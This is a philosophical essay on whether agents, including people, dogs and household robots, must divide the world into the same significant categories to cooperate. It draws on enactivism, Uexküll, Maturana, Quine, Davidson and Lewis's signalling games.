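# Does cooperation require agents to divide the world into the same significant parts?

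## What the claim says and how strong it can be

Enactivism is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that a mind is an activity of a living body, and that each organism, through its body and needs, brings about its own world of significant things. This seems to imply that agents can cooperate only if they divide the world into the same significant parts. If what an agent can act on depends on what kind of creature it is, then two sufficiently different agents are not dealing with the same things, and it is hard to see how they could do anything together. The claim concerns cooperation between people and their dogs, people from different trades, and people and machines. It has stronger and weaker forms, and it is easy to mistake evidence against one form for evidence against another.

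Suppose a person and a household robot are clearing a table after dinner. The robot sorts things into crockery, food, paper and rubbish, and has a place for each. One cracked cup belonged to the person's grandmother, and the person considers it a keepsake. The robot has no category for keepsakes, or anything close to it, and puts the cup in the bin because it is too broken to drink from.

Keepsakes don't share an appearance. A cup, a ticket stub and a pebble can all be keepsakes, while an identical cup from the same factory is not one. An object becomes a keepsake through its place in somebody's life. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating AI systems, makes the general point, in enactive terms, that relevance arises only in embodied, situated interaction and is not a property of the input or the task. So one diagnosis of their failure is that the robot has no life in which it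 could lose anything, and would keep making this mistake however many cups it handled. A second diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the robot's body, is that the robot lacks a category and would stop making the mistake if it acquired that category by any means.

But a simpler solution is for the person to put a blue tray on the table and for the robot to leave alone whatever is on it. They then clear the table every evening and the cup stays safe, although the robot still has no category of keepsakes. If that is good enough, all they lacked was a link between the person's category and the robot's behaviour.

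Each diagnosis goes with a different reading of the claim. Whether the tray really is good enough depends partly on what "cooperate" covers.

### Four grades of cooperation

Cooperation is acting together in a way that serves an end the agents share, or ends that fit together. Coordination is wider: agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, whether or not they share any end. Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, a philosophical paper on the everyday notion, illustrates the difference with two boxers locked in a clinch. Each adjusts every movement to the other's, and each does so to frustrate the other. (He calls this coordination only in a weak sense, and keeps the plain word for activities that interlock in the service of a common purpose.)

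People also use "cooperation" for things that require very different amounts from the agents. In *Social semantics*, a review of biologists' vocabulary for social behaviour, West, Griffin and Gardner warn that using one term for different things can hold a science back. Four grades of cooperation cover most of this range.

The lowest grade of cooperation is mutually useful behaviour. When a person shakes a tablecloth out of the back door and a sparrow eats the crumbs, both gain, and neither has to take any notice of the other. It is doubtful whether this counts as cooperation. Salomone-Sehr imagines two people picking up bottles on the same beach without regard to each other. Although they have the same purpose, on his account they do not coordinate and so do not cooperate. The grade belongs on the scale because some theorists define cooperation by mutual benefit.

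The next case is coordinated action towards one outcome. The person stacks plates at the edge of the table, the robot fetches the stacks, and the table empties. Their actions fit together, but neither needs to have the empty table in mind. Salomone-Sehr's main example is a large firm whose assembly-line workers do what their jobs require and neither know nor care what their contribution is for. He holds that they cooperate, provided nobody undermines anybody else's agency through coercion or exploitation. He even counts commuters who steer round one another in a crowded station as cooperating.

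In the third grade, joint action, both agents represent the goal. The person and the robot both aim to clear the table, and each treats the other's actions as contributions, so the robot opens the dishwasher when the person's hands are full. Movements alone do not always show whether an action is joint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the philosopher John Searle's example of people in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be acting together. Accounts differ on how much each agent must understand of the other's mind. *Intentional joint agency* (2013) argues for a modest requirement, since young children seem to act jointly long before they master the mind-reading skills that the standard accounts presuppose.

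The highest grade adds commitments. The person and the robot have agreed to clear the table, and if one walks off halfway, the other has grounds for complaint. Philosophers discuss this grade and the one below it under the heading of shared intention, the state that supposedly makes several people's actions something they intend to do together. They disagree about how strongly it binds the participants. Margaret Gilbert, for instance, holds that no participant can withdraw unless the others agree. Even at this grade, the participants need not agree on why they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

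### Categories, representations and enacted worlds

A category is a group of things or situations that an agent treats alike in perception, thought or action. The agent does not need a word for the group or a mental definition of it. A dog that runs to the door when it hears any bunch of keys jingle has a category of key sounds, and the robot, once it has learned its rule, has a category of things on the tray. Two agents share a category to the extent that they treat the same things alike, so they can share one mostly, or only for a particular purpose.

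A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour. If the robot stores a plan of the table and steers by it, the plan is a representation. Many enactivists deny that an agent can only have a category by representing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the original version of the theory rejects the idea that minds collect information about a ready-made world and build representations from it. On this view, an organism's environment is already full of things that matter to it, and a purely physical description would leave out that significance.

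An enactivist of this kind therefore cannot claim, and does not have to defend, that cooperation requires shared representations. Both camps can claim that cooperation requires shared categories, as long as treating things alike in action is enough for having a category. The third grade of cooperation is more awkward because it is defined partly by a goal that both agents represent. Anyone who denies that basic cognition involves representations needs another way to describe what two agents share when both are trying to clear the table.

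### Three readings of the claim

On the *similar-body reading*, cooperation requires agents with similar bodies, needs or internal organisation. The robot would have to be something that can have a stake in what happens. It is far from settled what "similar" could mean for a machine. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves open whether a machine's self-maintenance would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned competence, and whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense.

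On the *same-categories reading*, cooperating agents may have different bodies, but they must already have the same relevant categories. The battery-powered robot, for example, would need the category "keepsake", or one that picks out the same objects.

On the *workable-mapping reading*, the categories may differ too, if signals or habits link them well enough for the task. The blue tray is a mapping of this kind. *Mind Reading at Work* (Wallis 2021) describes another, in a design for a telephone system that takes pizza orders. The caller may have a pizza in mind, while the system has a procedure with slots for wanted and unwanted toppings. Wallis argues that the two have separate models of a pizza, not a shared one, and rely on ordinary conversation to correct misunderstandings. If a caller wants "absolutely no olives", the system might run its allergy check and ask about olive oil. The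 caller may find the question odd, but the system explains why it asked, and the order goes through. Wallis presents this as an enactivist model of conversation, so one can be sympathetic to enactivism without accepting the stronger readings.

The readings run from strongest to weakest only if bodies fix categories. Otherwise, evidence against the similar-body reading need not count against the same-categories reading, or vice versa. A cook and a botanist have similar bodies but disagree about which leftovers are fruit. If they still manage to put the fruit away together, that counts against the same-categories reading but not the similar-body reading. A robot that had human categories and helped clear the table smoothly would count against only the similar-body reading.

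Each reading also makes a separate claim about each grade.

| Grade of cooperation | Similar-body reading | Same-categories reading | Workable-mapping reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually useful behaviour | Must two agents have similar needs to benefit each other? | Must they group things alike to benefit each other? | Must any signal or habit link their groupings? |
| Coordinated action towards one outcome | Must their bodies be alike for their actions to interlock? | Must both single out the same objects? | Must a cue tie what one singles out to what the other does? |
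| Joint action with a goal both represent | Must they be alike to have the same goal? | Must "done" cover the same situations for both? | Must they have a way to notice and repair a mismatch about the goal? |
| Joint action with commitments | Must both have something at stake to be able to commit themselves? | Must both group the same acts as keeping or breaking the agreement? | Must they have a way to settle what the agreement covers? |

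The sparrow profits from the crumbs even though its needs overlap only a little with the person's and its body and way of life are very different. This counts against the similar-body reading in the top row but has no bearing on the bottom row. Conversely, even if it turned out that only a creature with something to lose can commit itself to anything, industrial robots and the people beside them could go on interlocking their work as before.

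### Whether sharing is necessary, whether it helps, and when it arises

All three readings state requirements. Someone might instead claim only that shared categories help. A robot that had the category "keepsake" would spare the cup on evenings when the person forgot the tray, and it would need to ask fewer questions. Those are good reasons to want such a robot, but the pair who rely on a tray still succeed without the shared category.

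Even if cooperation requires agents to divide the world into the same significant parts, doing so may not be enough for cooperation. Salomone-Sehr describes prisoners of war who build a bridge under their captors' coercion. Captors and prisoners have similar bodies, presumably agree on what a bridge is, and may even share the intention to build it, but he denies that they cooperate. Some writers on AI infer agreement from similarity, which is a claim about what is sufficient. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, expects that AI systems with the right kind of embodiment will share human moral foundations. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that people "must" make relevant to AI what is relevant to humans, but he formally argues only that if humans and AI systems are similar kinds of being, their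 values will align. This leaves open whether dissimilar beings could share values by another route. He also denies that similarity guarantees anything, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. His subject is also value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that fit human ones, which is different from cooperation, since the rival legislators cooperate without aligned values.

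Shared categories could be necessary for cooperation and also a product of it, just as balance is necessary for riding a bicycle but people acquire it by riding. Several authors put the sharing first. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that values depend on concepts, so people and machines have to align their representations of a situation to align their values successfully. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) likewise argues that value alignment depends on aligned state representations, as a matter of "operational order", but grants that current training methods work well where representations are already tacitly aligned. This concession points to a practical difficulty, because a precondition that holds in nearly every observed case is very hard to distinguish from something that merely accompanies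 cooperation.

Other authors describe agreement as a product of interaction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as an iterative process in which people and machines adapt to each other. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) describes the enactive view that meaning emerges through taking part, rather than being stored first and applied afterwards. If that is right, an enactivist has a reason to doubt the same-categories reading, because it requires agents to share categories already.

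### What would count against each reading

If agents that divide the world into different significant parts genuinely cooperate even once, then cooperation doesn't require the same division. Their failures to cooperate are much weaker evidence that it does. When the robot threw out the cup, that showed only that this robot, with these habits, failed. The tray example shows how little we can conclude from such a failure.

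A counterexample to the similar-body reading would be a pair that cooperates at a stated grade despite having plainly different bodies, needs and organisation. It is hard to settle which pairs are plainly different. A person and a dog look very different, but both eat, tire and can die, so someone who thinks being alive is the similarity that matters will not accept this pair as a counterexample. That objection doesn't apply to a robot, but people designed the robot and chose its bins, so human needs may have shaped its behaviour from the start. The same is true of Wallis's pizza system, whose slots for toppings come from designers who know what people want on a pizza.

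The same-categories reading would be refuted by a pair who cooperate even though they group the things that matter to the task differently. The evidence that their groupings differ has to be independent of their success. In the robot's case this evidence is easy to get. The robot bins the cup if it is off the tray and leaves a dirty fork alone if it is on the tray, so its category is not "keepsake". A defender can reply that the pair do share a category, "things to leave alone". But if every successful link counts as a shared category, the same-categories reading becomes the workable-mapping reading. To keep the two readings distinct, defenders of the first have to say beforehand which categories are relevant. A pair who started with different categories and came to share them by working together would also count against the same-categories reading, since it requires agents to share categories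 before they cooperate.

A counterexample to the workable-mapping reading would be cooperation with no link between the things the two agents single out. The sparrow, in the lowest grade, may already be one, since nobody signals to it and it could find the crumbs without ever having noticed the person. From the second grade upwards, a counterexample is hard to imagine, because agents whose actions interlock must respond to something in common or to something in each other's behaviour. The reading is close to true by definition there, and the open questions are how good the mapping has to be, who has to set it up, and how well it handles something new. For example, the tray works for the cup but not for a ring that a guest has left beside the bread.

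## Organisms and the worlds they bring about, 1934 to 1991

The similar-body reading draws on an idea from biology, older than enactivism, that an animal's body determines which things exist for it to deal with. A dog and a tick in the same meadow would then share very few things to act on, and a robot without needs might have none. But some of the biologists who developed this idea also described how organisms change one another by living together, and this work supports a quite different conclusion about cooperation.

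### The tick and its Umwelt

The best-known version of the idea comes from *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), by the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll. He held that everything an animal perceives makes up its perception world, and everything it does to things makes up its effect world. Together they form a closed unit, the animal's *Umwelt* (the ordinary German word for environment).

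His example is the tick. After mating, a female tick climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal to pass underneath. She has no eyes and cannot hear. The smell of butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of mammals, makes her let go. If she lands on hair, the contact makes her run about, and she stops responding to the smell. When she reaches a bare patch of skin, its warmth makes her bore in and drink. The mammal also has a colour, a shape and a voice, but these are no part of her Umwelt. She is good at finding mammals, but she has no category of mammals and treats alike whatever gives off the acid and, later, whatever is warm.

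Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. Raisins matter in the gourmet's Umwelt and the acid matters in the tick's because each is biologically significant to one and not the other. His claim goes beyond animals noticing different parts of a common scene. He calls it an illusion that all living beings inhabit the same world. When we think of the tick's Umwelt as a small piece of the real surroundings, what we are calling the real surroundings is only the human Umwelt.

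Uexküll's institute in Hamburg applied this claim when it began training guide dogs in the 1930s. A dog walks under open windows and letter boxes without noticing them and takes little interest in kerbs, but any of these can hurt the blind person it is leading. According to *Semiotics in the interaction of guide dogs and visually impaired persons*, the trainers reasoned that an Umwelt is inseparable from a body plan, so they had to change the dog's body plan to bring human meanings into its Umwelt. They hitched the dog to a cart that imitated a person, which they called the "phantom man". Magnus (2014), in *Training guide dogs of the blind with the “phantom man” method*, describes how the dog incorporates the cart into its bodily self and so discovers objects that matter to a blind person but not in ordinary dog life. In Magnus's analysis, the last phase of the process is an Umwelt that the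 two species share.

The trainers made the dog's body more like a person's, which seems to favour the similar-body reading. But the dog became more like a person only in how much room it needed to get past things. It kept its own nose, diet and way of life, and letter boxes presumably mattered to it only as obstacles. The cart is also not essential. Magnus reports that some Central European schools still use it, but many other guide dogs have learned the job without one.

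### Self-production and structural coupling

Uexküll described animals' worlds but said little about what makes something a living subject. In *Biology of Language*, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana (1978) gives an answer he had worked out with his colleague Francisco Varela. A living system is *autopoietic*, or self-producing. It is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together.

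Maturana distinguishes the organisation of a system from its structure. Its organisation is the set of relations that make it a member of a certain class, and its structure is the actual parts and relations of a particular specimen. A tick and a dog differ greatly in structure, but both are autopoietic, so in this sense they have the same organisation.

An outside event can trigger a change in such a system, but the system's own structure determines what the change will be. Maturana therefore rejects the idea that an organism takes in instructions or information from its environment. He imagines a pilot who lands in heavy fog by instruments alone. When his wife and friends congratulate him, he is puzzled, because all he did was work the controls to get a certain sequence of readings. The landing exists for people who can see the aircraft and the ground together, and nothing in the cockpit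 had to correspond to it.

If organisms never receive instructions, something else must explain why their behaviour suits their surroundings so well. Maturana's explanation is *structural coupling*. When similar events repeatedly affect a system whose structure can change, they select changes that allow it to continue as such events recur. If no such change is possible, the system may disintegrate. When the surroundings include another system that can change, each can select changes in the other until their behaviour interlocks.

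When a dog first scratches at the back door, its owner comes to see what the noise is. After some months the dog gives one light scratch and waits, and the owner gets up without thinking about it. Maturana calls a body of interlocked behaviour like this a *consensual domain* when it results from organisms changing together during their lifetimes. "Consensual" here does not imply any agreement. The behaviours are arbitrary, since a bark would have worked as well as a scratch. They have their role only within that history, so a scratch at a neighbour's door might achieve nothing.

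Maturana adds that a newcomer can replace any member of a consensual domain if it has the same structure in the respects that matter to the coupling. The domain is closed with regard to its behaviours, but open with regard to "the organisms or systems that realize it". A household robot could therefore take over from the owner if it opened the door at a light scratch as the owner does, even though it has no metabolism.

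### Sugar, colour and what "bringing forth a world" means

Later enactivists call an organism's side of this process sense-making, by which they mean that the organism regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to its own needs. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, illustrate it with bacteria in water that contains sugar. The bacteria tumble until they happen to face a direction in which the sugar gets more concentrated, and then swim that way. A sugar molecule is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism can use it.

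Thompson and Stapleton argue that self-production, or autopoiesis, doesn't suffice for sense-making, because the only standard it supplies is whether the organism goes on existing, which is all-or-nothing. A bacterium that swims towards more sugar is improving its situation, which requires a standard by which some conditions are better than others. So they add *adaptivity*, the capacity of a system to regulate its states according to how well they support its survival. They also hold that autonomy, a broader property than autopoiesis, is what matters for cognition. A system is autonomous if its processes sustain one another and the whole under conditions in which they would otherwise run down. Autopoiesis is the form autonomy takes in a cell, and they see no reason in principle why it should be the only form. That makes it harder to say which bodies count as similar. An enactivist who accepts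 this can't exclude a machine just because it isn't made of cells, but can still ask whether it sustains itself.

Varela carried these ideas into cognitive science in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), written with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The book named the enactive approach and defined cognition as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". It combined the biology with phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and with Buddhist thought. It also made the account of perception more specific, holding that perception consists in action guided by perception and that an agent's cognitive structures emerge from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that make such action possible.

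Colour was one of the main examples in *The Embodied Mind*. A tomato and a lime reflect different mixtures of light, but the physics of light doesn't determine where red ends and orange begins, or whether there should be such a boundary. That depends on the perceiver's eyes and nervous system. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in their eyes and many birds have four, so we shouldn't expect a bird to sort a paint chart as a person would. According to the book, people still share colour categories because they share a biology and a culture.

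This example explains why creatures with similar bodies agree, but it does not show that creatures with different bodies can't. It also mentions culture, which people get from dealing with one another, so some of the agreement is a product of interaction. Different colour vision need not prevent coordination. A trainer can teach a pigeon to peck at a red disc and leave a green one alone, even if neither disc looks the same to both of them.

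In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) uses "world" to mean surroundings as they are present to a living being, where some things stand out, others recede, and all have their place in a web of meaningful relations. He distinguishes this from nature as physics describes it, and writes that nature contains our world. He rejects two ideas that the phrase "bringing forth a world" suggests to some readers, that organisms create the universe and that each is shut up in its own imagination. He also rejects the popular theory that we perceive only a model inside our brains, arguing that the brain would then be just one more item in the model.

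He does assert that the perceiver helps to make the objects of perception what they are. In his example, the stimulation your eyes receive stays the same as they move along a straight line but changes as they move along a curve. On this theory, being straight, for a perceiver, consists partly in that pattern of movement and stimulation. The philosopher Alva Noë, who developed the theory, long preferred to say that we make experience and not the world, but he now accepts that we alter the world by acting in it and to that extent make it.

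Thompson takes up this last point, since organisms also bring forth worlds in a material sense, by building nests and dams, wearing trails and casting shade. Other organisms can share these material worlds. Ducks can use the pond behind a beaver's dam, although they do not build dams and may have no category for them.

### From different worlds to similar bodies

We can build an argument for the similar-body reading from these ideas. The following version is a reconstruction, and we shouldn't attribute it to Uexküll, Maturana or *The Embodied Mind*.

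1. What is significant for an agent depends on its organisation.
2. Agents with different organisations therefore single out different significant parts of their surroundings.
3. Cooperation needs a common object, something that is significant for both agents.
4. So cooperation needs agents with similar organisation.

Step 1 is well supported for living things, as the tick and the bacteria show, but only if "organisation" is used loosely to cover bodies, needs and nervous systems. In Maturana's technical sense, all living things share an organisation, so the argument would have no bearing on whether a tick and a dog can cooperate. Step 1 should also allow for history. Weeks of pulling a cart change what a dog finds significant, and learning to listen for a scratch at the door changes what an owner finds significant.

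Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The price of a house depends on its size and location, but a small house in the city can cost as much as a large one in the country. Similarly, organisms that are organised differently can find the same thing significant. Sugar attracts both bacteria and children. Maturana makes the related point that organisms can court, hunt or speak in the same ways through different physiological processes. Step 2 is true if it means that unlike agents will differ about many things. But to support the conclusion, it would have to mean that they differ about whatever they need for the task at hand, which nobody can establish without looking at the task.

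The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can mean two things. It could mean that both agents must already single out the object under the same category. Step 3 then amounts to the same-categories reading, so anyone who doubts that reading will reject the step, and the argument gives them no independent reason to accept it. Or it could mean only that both agents must respond to the same thing, whatever each takes it to be. This is plausible for every grade of cooperation above mutually useful behaviour, but unlike agents can often satisfy it. For example, a guide dog and its owner both respond to a kerb, though their concerns differ. The dog stops because it has learned to, and the owner feels for the edge with one foot because a fall could break a hip.

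A follower of Uexküll could object that there is no single kerb, only one in the dog's Umwelt and another in the owner's. Taken literally, this raises just as much of a problem for two people, since no two people have exactly the same body or history. Thompson's version of enactivism avoids the problem by holding that nature contains the worlds organisms bring forth, so the dog and its owner can come up against the same piece of stone without its being the same object for both of them.

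The conclusion is also too strong for the premises. Even if we grant steps 1 to 3, two agents with just one significant thing in common could cooperate over it, however different they were otherwise. It follows at most that they must be alike in whatever respects make that thing significant to both. This is much closer to what Maturana requires of a newcomer to a consensual domain than to a demand for similar bodies.

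Structural coupling starts from the same premise, that significance depends on an agent's structure, but leads to a rival conclusion. If two agents with little in common can both change, and they keep affecting each other, their structures will change, and what is significant for each may change too. The scratch at the door had no significance for the owner before the dog came. After months of living together, both respond to it reliably. On this account, unlike systems can come to have an object in common by interacting, so lacking one at the start doesn't prevent them from cooperating later.

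Varela seems to have accepted that very different organisms can coordinate their behaviour. Thompson quotes a passage from Varela's 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy* in which the biological model of a conversation is interaction between species that settles into a stable ecosystem. Ecosystems include predators and prey, so the comparison is evidence about coordination, not cooperation. But it would be an odd choice for someone who believed that interlocked behaviour requires similar bodies. Later enactivists developed this side of the theory as participatory sense-making.

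The rival conclusion is only that coupling *can* create common objects, which doesn't guarantee that it will for any particular pair. A tick can learn little or nothing from the animal it bites, and a machine with fixed rules learns nothing from its users, so in such cases any fit must come from evolution, a designer or the other party.

### How much similarity Maturana requires

Maturana states explicitly that some kinds of coordination require organisms to be alike. He first does so in *Biology of Cognition* (1970), which distinguishes two ways in which one organism can modify another's behaviour. In the first, as in courtship or a fight, each animal's next move depends on the other's last one, and their behaviour forms an interlocked chain. He does not say that this requires similarity. In the second, one organism *orients* another, directing it towards something other than their present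 interaction. Maturana calls this communication, and says that it can take place only if the two organisms' domains of interactions, the ranges of things they can interact with, are "widely coincident".

A few pages later, Maturana gives a condition much weaker than "similar". Two organisms can develop a conventional system for orienting each other towards cooperative interactions only if their domains are "to some extent comparable". He does not reconcile the two phrases. Both are necessary conditions on what the organisms can interact with, not on how their bodies are built, though bodies matter indirectly, since a creature without eyes can't be shown a picture. A person and a dog easily meet the weaker condition because both can see a ball, hear a whistle and bump into a gate.

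In the same work he denies that speaker and listener ever have identical cognitive domains. The listener's own state determines what an utterance directs the listener to, whatever it meant to the speaker. He thinks we overlook this because we tacitly assume that other people are the same as us, so misunderstandings surprise us. He also says that consensus arises only through cooperative interactions, in which each organism's behaviour comes to serve the maintenance of both. If so, at least some cooperation must come before consensus, which is hard to reconcile with requiring the parties to agree in their categories first.

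In the 1978 paper, Maturana discusses attempts to teach chimpanzees to communicate with people through signs. He says they succeeded when both species could make enough arbitrary distinctions, for example between visual or manual signs, and when these were linked to a comparable range of distinctions that had biological significance for both. When the ranges did not match, no expanding system of language developed. This condition is the nearest he comes to the same-categories reading, but it applies to a language that can keep growing, which is more than most cooperation needs. He mentions the experiments only briefly, as an illustration, and gives no general way to tell beforehand whether two ranges match, so it's easy to attribute any failure to a mismatch.

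He says explicitly that members of a consensual domain need not have similar physiologies. They may speak by the same rules even though different internal processes generate their speech. If their physiologies do correspond, he calls that a matter of historical contingency and "not of structural necessity". This is hard to reconcile with the similar-body reading, at least if that reading requires internal similarity.

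Maturana holds that communication requires the parties to match, in the sense that each state of the sender triggers one definite state in the receiver. The states need not resemble each other. A light scratch can match an owner getting out of a chair, so long as the scratch reliably brings about the getting up. This puts his view close to the workable-mapping reading. An engineer can build such a match into a pair of devices, but Maturana says that organisms reach it through what he calls conversation, in which participants who do not yet match keep changing until they do. Something has to keep them together in the meantime, and he suggests common interest, friendship, love or confinement in the same place.

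## Translation, signals and common ground, 1960 to 1996

Maturana approached communication as a biologist. Philosophers of language approached a similar problem by asking how anyone could learn what speakers of an unknown language mean, and how much the two parties must have in common to make that possible. Psychologists and sociologists later studied people who had to work together without ready-made names for things, or without agreeing on the purpose of the work. Most of their evidence concerns humans, so it bears more on the same-categories and workable-mapping readings than on the similar-body reading.

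### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people assent or dissent. Quine uses *stimulus meaning* for the stimulations that would prompt assent to a sentence, together with those that would prompt dissent.

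We shouldn't expect the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" to match exactly. Local people may recognise a badly glimpsed rabbit by a kind of fly that stays near rabbits and that the linguist has never heard of. One of them may dissent from "Gavagai" even though he can plainly see a rabbit's ears, because the rabbit is in no position to be shot and he has mistaken the linguist's reason for asking. Quine thinks the linguist can accept such discrepancies, because translators work with close approximations.

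Quine's famous argument applies even if exactly the same stimulations prompt "Gavagai" and "Rabbit". The word "gavagai" could still apply to whole rabbits, brief stages of rabbits' lives, or undetached rabbit parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to translate "same", and Quine argues that adjusting that translation can preserve any of the rival translations of "gavagai". A linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes that the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

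Someone who thought in rabbits and someone who thought in rabbit stages could therefore hunt together all their lives without difficulty, because whatever made one shout would make the other shout. This is a poor counterexample to the same-categories reading, since Quine's point is that there is no independent evidence that their groupings differ. If having a category means treating things alike, the two hunters share their categories. Quine grants that we can discover what an organism counts as similar, even if it can't speak, by conditioning its responses. But he thinks behaviour leaves open how a speaker divides the world into objects, and so whether two acts of pointing pick out one thing or two.

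Some philosophers disagree that behaviour leaves this open. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) mentions counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. Evans looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" applied to parts of rabbits, we might expect people to assent to "white gavagai" when a brown rabbit with one white foot goes by.

Colour words are a more ordinary case, which Quine mentions only in passing. Remote languages group shades differently, so there may be no simple local sentence that people would assent to in exactly the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Red". This difference does show up in behaviour. If speakers of two such languages sort dyed wool together, they will put some skeins in different baskets. That may ruin a carpet, or it may not matter if the customer only wants the dark wool separated from the light. For Quine, "Red" is a good translation of a local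 sentence to the extent that the two agree in both their clear and their doubtful cases. He gives no amount of agreement that would be enough for every purpose.

### Davidson and the assumption of agreement

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, took over Quine's problem and reached a conclusion that sounds like the view that agents must share the same categories. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the circle facing an interpreter who starts from nothing. The interpreter has to know what the speaker believes to work out what a sentence means, but has to know what the speaker's sentences mean to find out what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution is for the interpreter to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are right, as the interpreter judges them, and look for meanings that fit. He called this the principle of charity, but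 he considered it a necessary part of interpreting someone rather than an optional kindness.

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) Your companion may be mistaken about the boat, but if the light is good and the view is clear, it's more likely that he sees exactly what you see and uses the word "yawl" differently. You can tell this only because you assume he agrees with you about boats, masts, the weather and many other things.

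The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means the interpreter looks for a reasonable amount of consistency in the speaker's thoughts. Correspondence means the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. If we couldn't apply these assumptions to a creature, we would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs to it, even very strange ones. Davidson went further and argued that we can make no sense of a language, or a way of dividing up the world, that is wholly untranslatable into ours.

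Correspondence is close to the same-categories reading, but it requires much less than identical categories. The two sailors apply "yawl" to different boats, yet they can discover the difference and sail together. Davidson's argument is about speech and belief, and Salomone-Sehr's assembly-line workers don't need to interpret one another's thoughts, so the argument has little bearing on coordinated action towards one outcome. It matters more for joint action with commitments, because people who make an agreement have to understand what the other is promising. If Davidson is right, they can do so only if they already agree about other things.

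How much this matters for two very different agents depends on whether the background agreement is real. A critic can point out that an interpreter who assumes agreement is bound to find some. Davidson would answer that no further standard could show that the speaker disagrees with us about nearly everything. His answer is more convincing for people who talk than for a dog or a sorting machine, because we can test what the dog or machine responds to without first deciding what it believes.

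### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis wrote *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea that meaning rests on convention, which Quine had attacked, according to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020). One difficulty is that people would seem to need a language to agree on their first conventions. Lewis replied that conventions don't need agreements. For him, a convention, such as driving on the right, is a regularity that people keep up because each expects the others to and prefers to conform if they do, although some other regularity would have served as well. Lewis also required that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Michael Bratman later included a similar condition in his account of shared intention.

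Lewis applied this to meaning through a simple model, the *signalling game*. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has a right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. Lewis's starting example was the lantern code Paul Revere arranged in 1775, with one lantern in a Boston church tower if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well. Lewis called a pair of strategies a *signalling system* if it leads to the right act in every state.

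Players can also get stuck in a worse pattern, where no information gets through. Suppose the watcher in the tower always hangs one lantern, whatever the British do, and the riders ignore it. Neither side gains by changing alone, because the riders would ignore a real signal, and paying attention to a lantern that never changes would not help them.

### Sorting by colour and by texture

The game shows how two agents with no category in common can do a job that neither could do alone. Suppose A and B have to sort items that are either red or green and either soft or hard, and that all four kinds are equally common. Red soft items go in bin 1 and everything else in bin 2. A senses only colour, while B, who does the sorting, senses only texture.

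Without a signal, B can sort every hard item correctly by putting it in bin 2. Half of the soft items are red, so any rule B follows for soft items will sort half of them correctly. Its best success rate is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. B could do just as well by putting everything in bin 2 without touching it, so its sense of texture doesn't help on its own.

Now let A buzz when an item is red and stay silent when it is green. The signal is one bit, since it has two possible values. B puts an item in bin 1 if it is soft and A has buzzed, and in bin 2 otherwise.

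| Item | A's signal | What B feels | Right bin | B without the signal | B with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and soft | Buzz | Soft | 1 | Has to guess | 1 |
| Green and soft | Silence | Soft | 2 | Has to guess | 2 |
| Red and hard | Buzz | Hard | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Green and hard | Silence | Hard | 2 | 2 | 2 |

B now gets every item right, although A still can't feel texture and B still can't see colour. They would do equally well if A buzzed for green and B acted accordingly. But if A buzzes for red while B acts as though the buzz stood for green, B will put every soft item in the wrong bin and its success rate will fall to 50%, worse than with no signal. Neither agent's categories change between these cases, only the link between A's categories and B's.

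Someone could tell A and B the code in advance, or they might find it themselves. When the item is soft, they are playing Lewis's game with two equally likely states. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that simple games of this sort evolve into a signalling system from nearly every starting point. NetLogo, a program for running simulations, has a version in which the players start by signalling and guessing at random. Each success strengthens the association they just used, and a code emerges without prior agreement. Researchers have since had robots and neural networks settle on names for things in a similar way.

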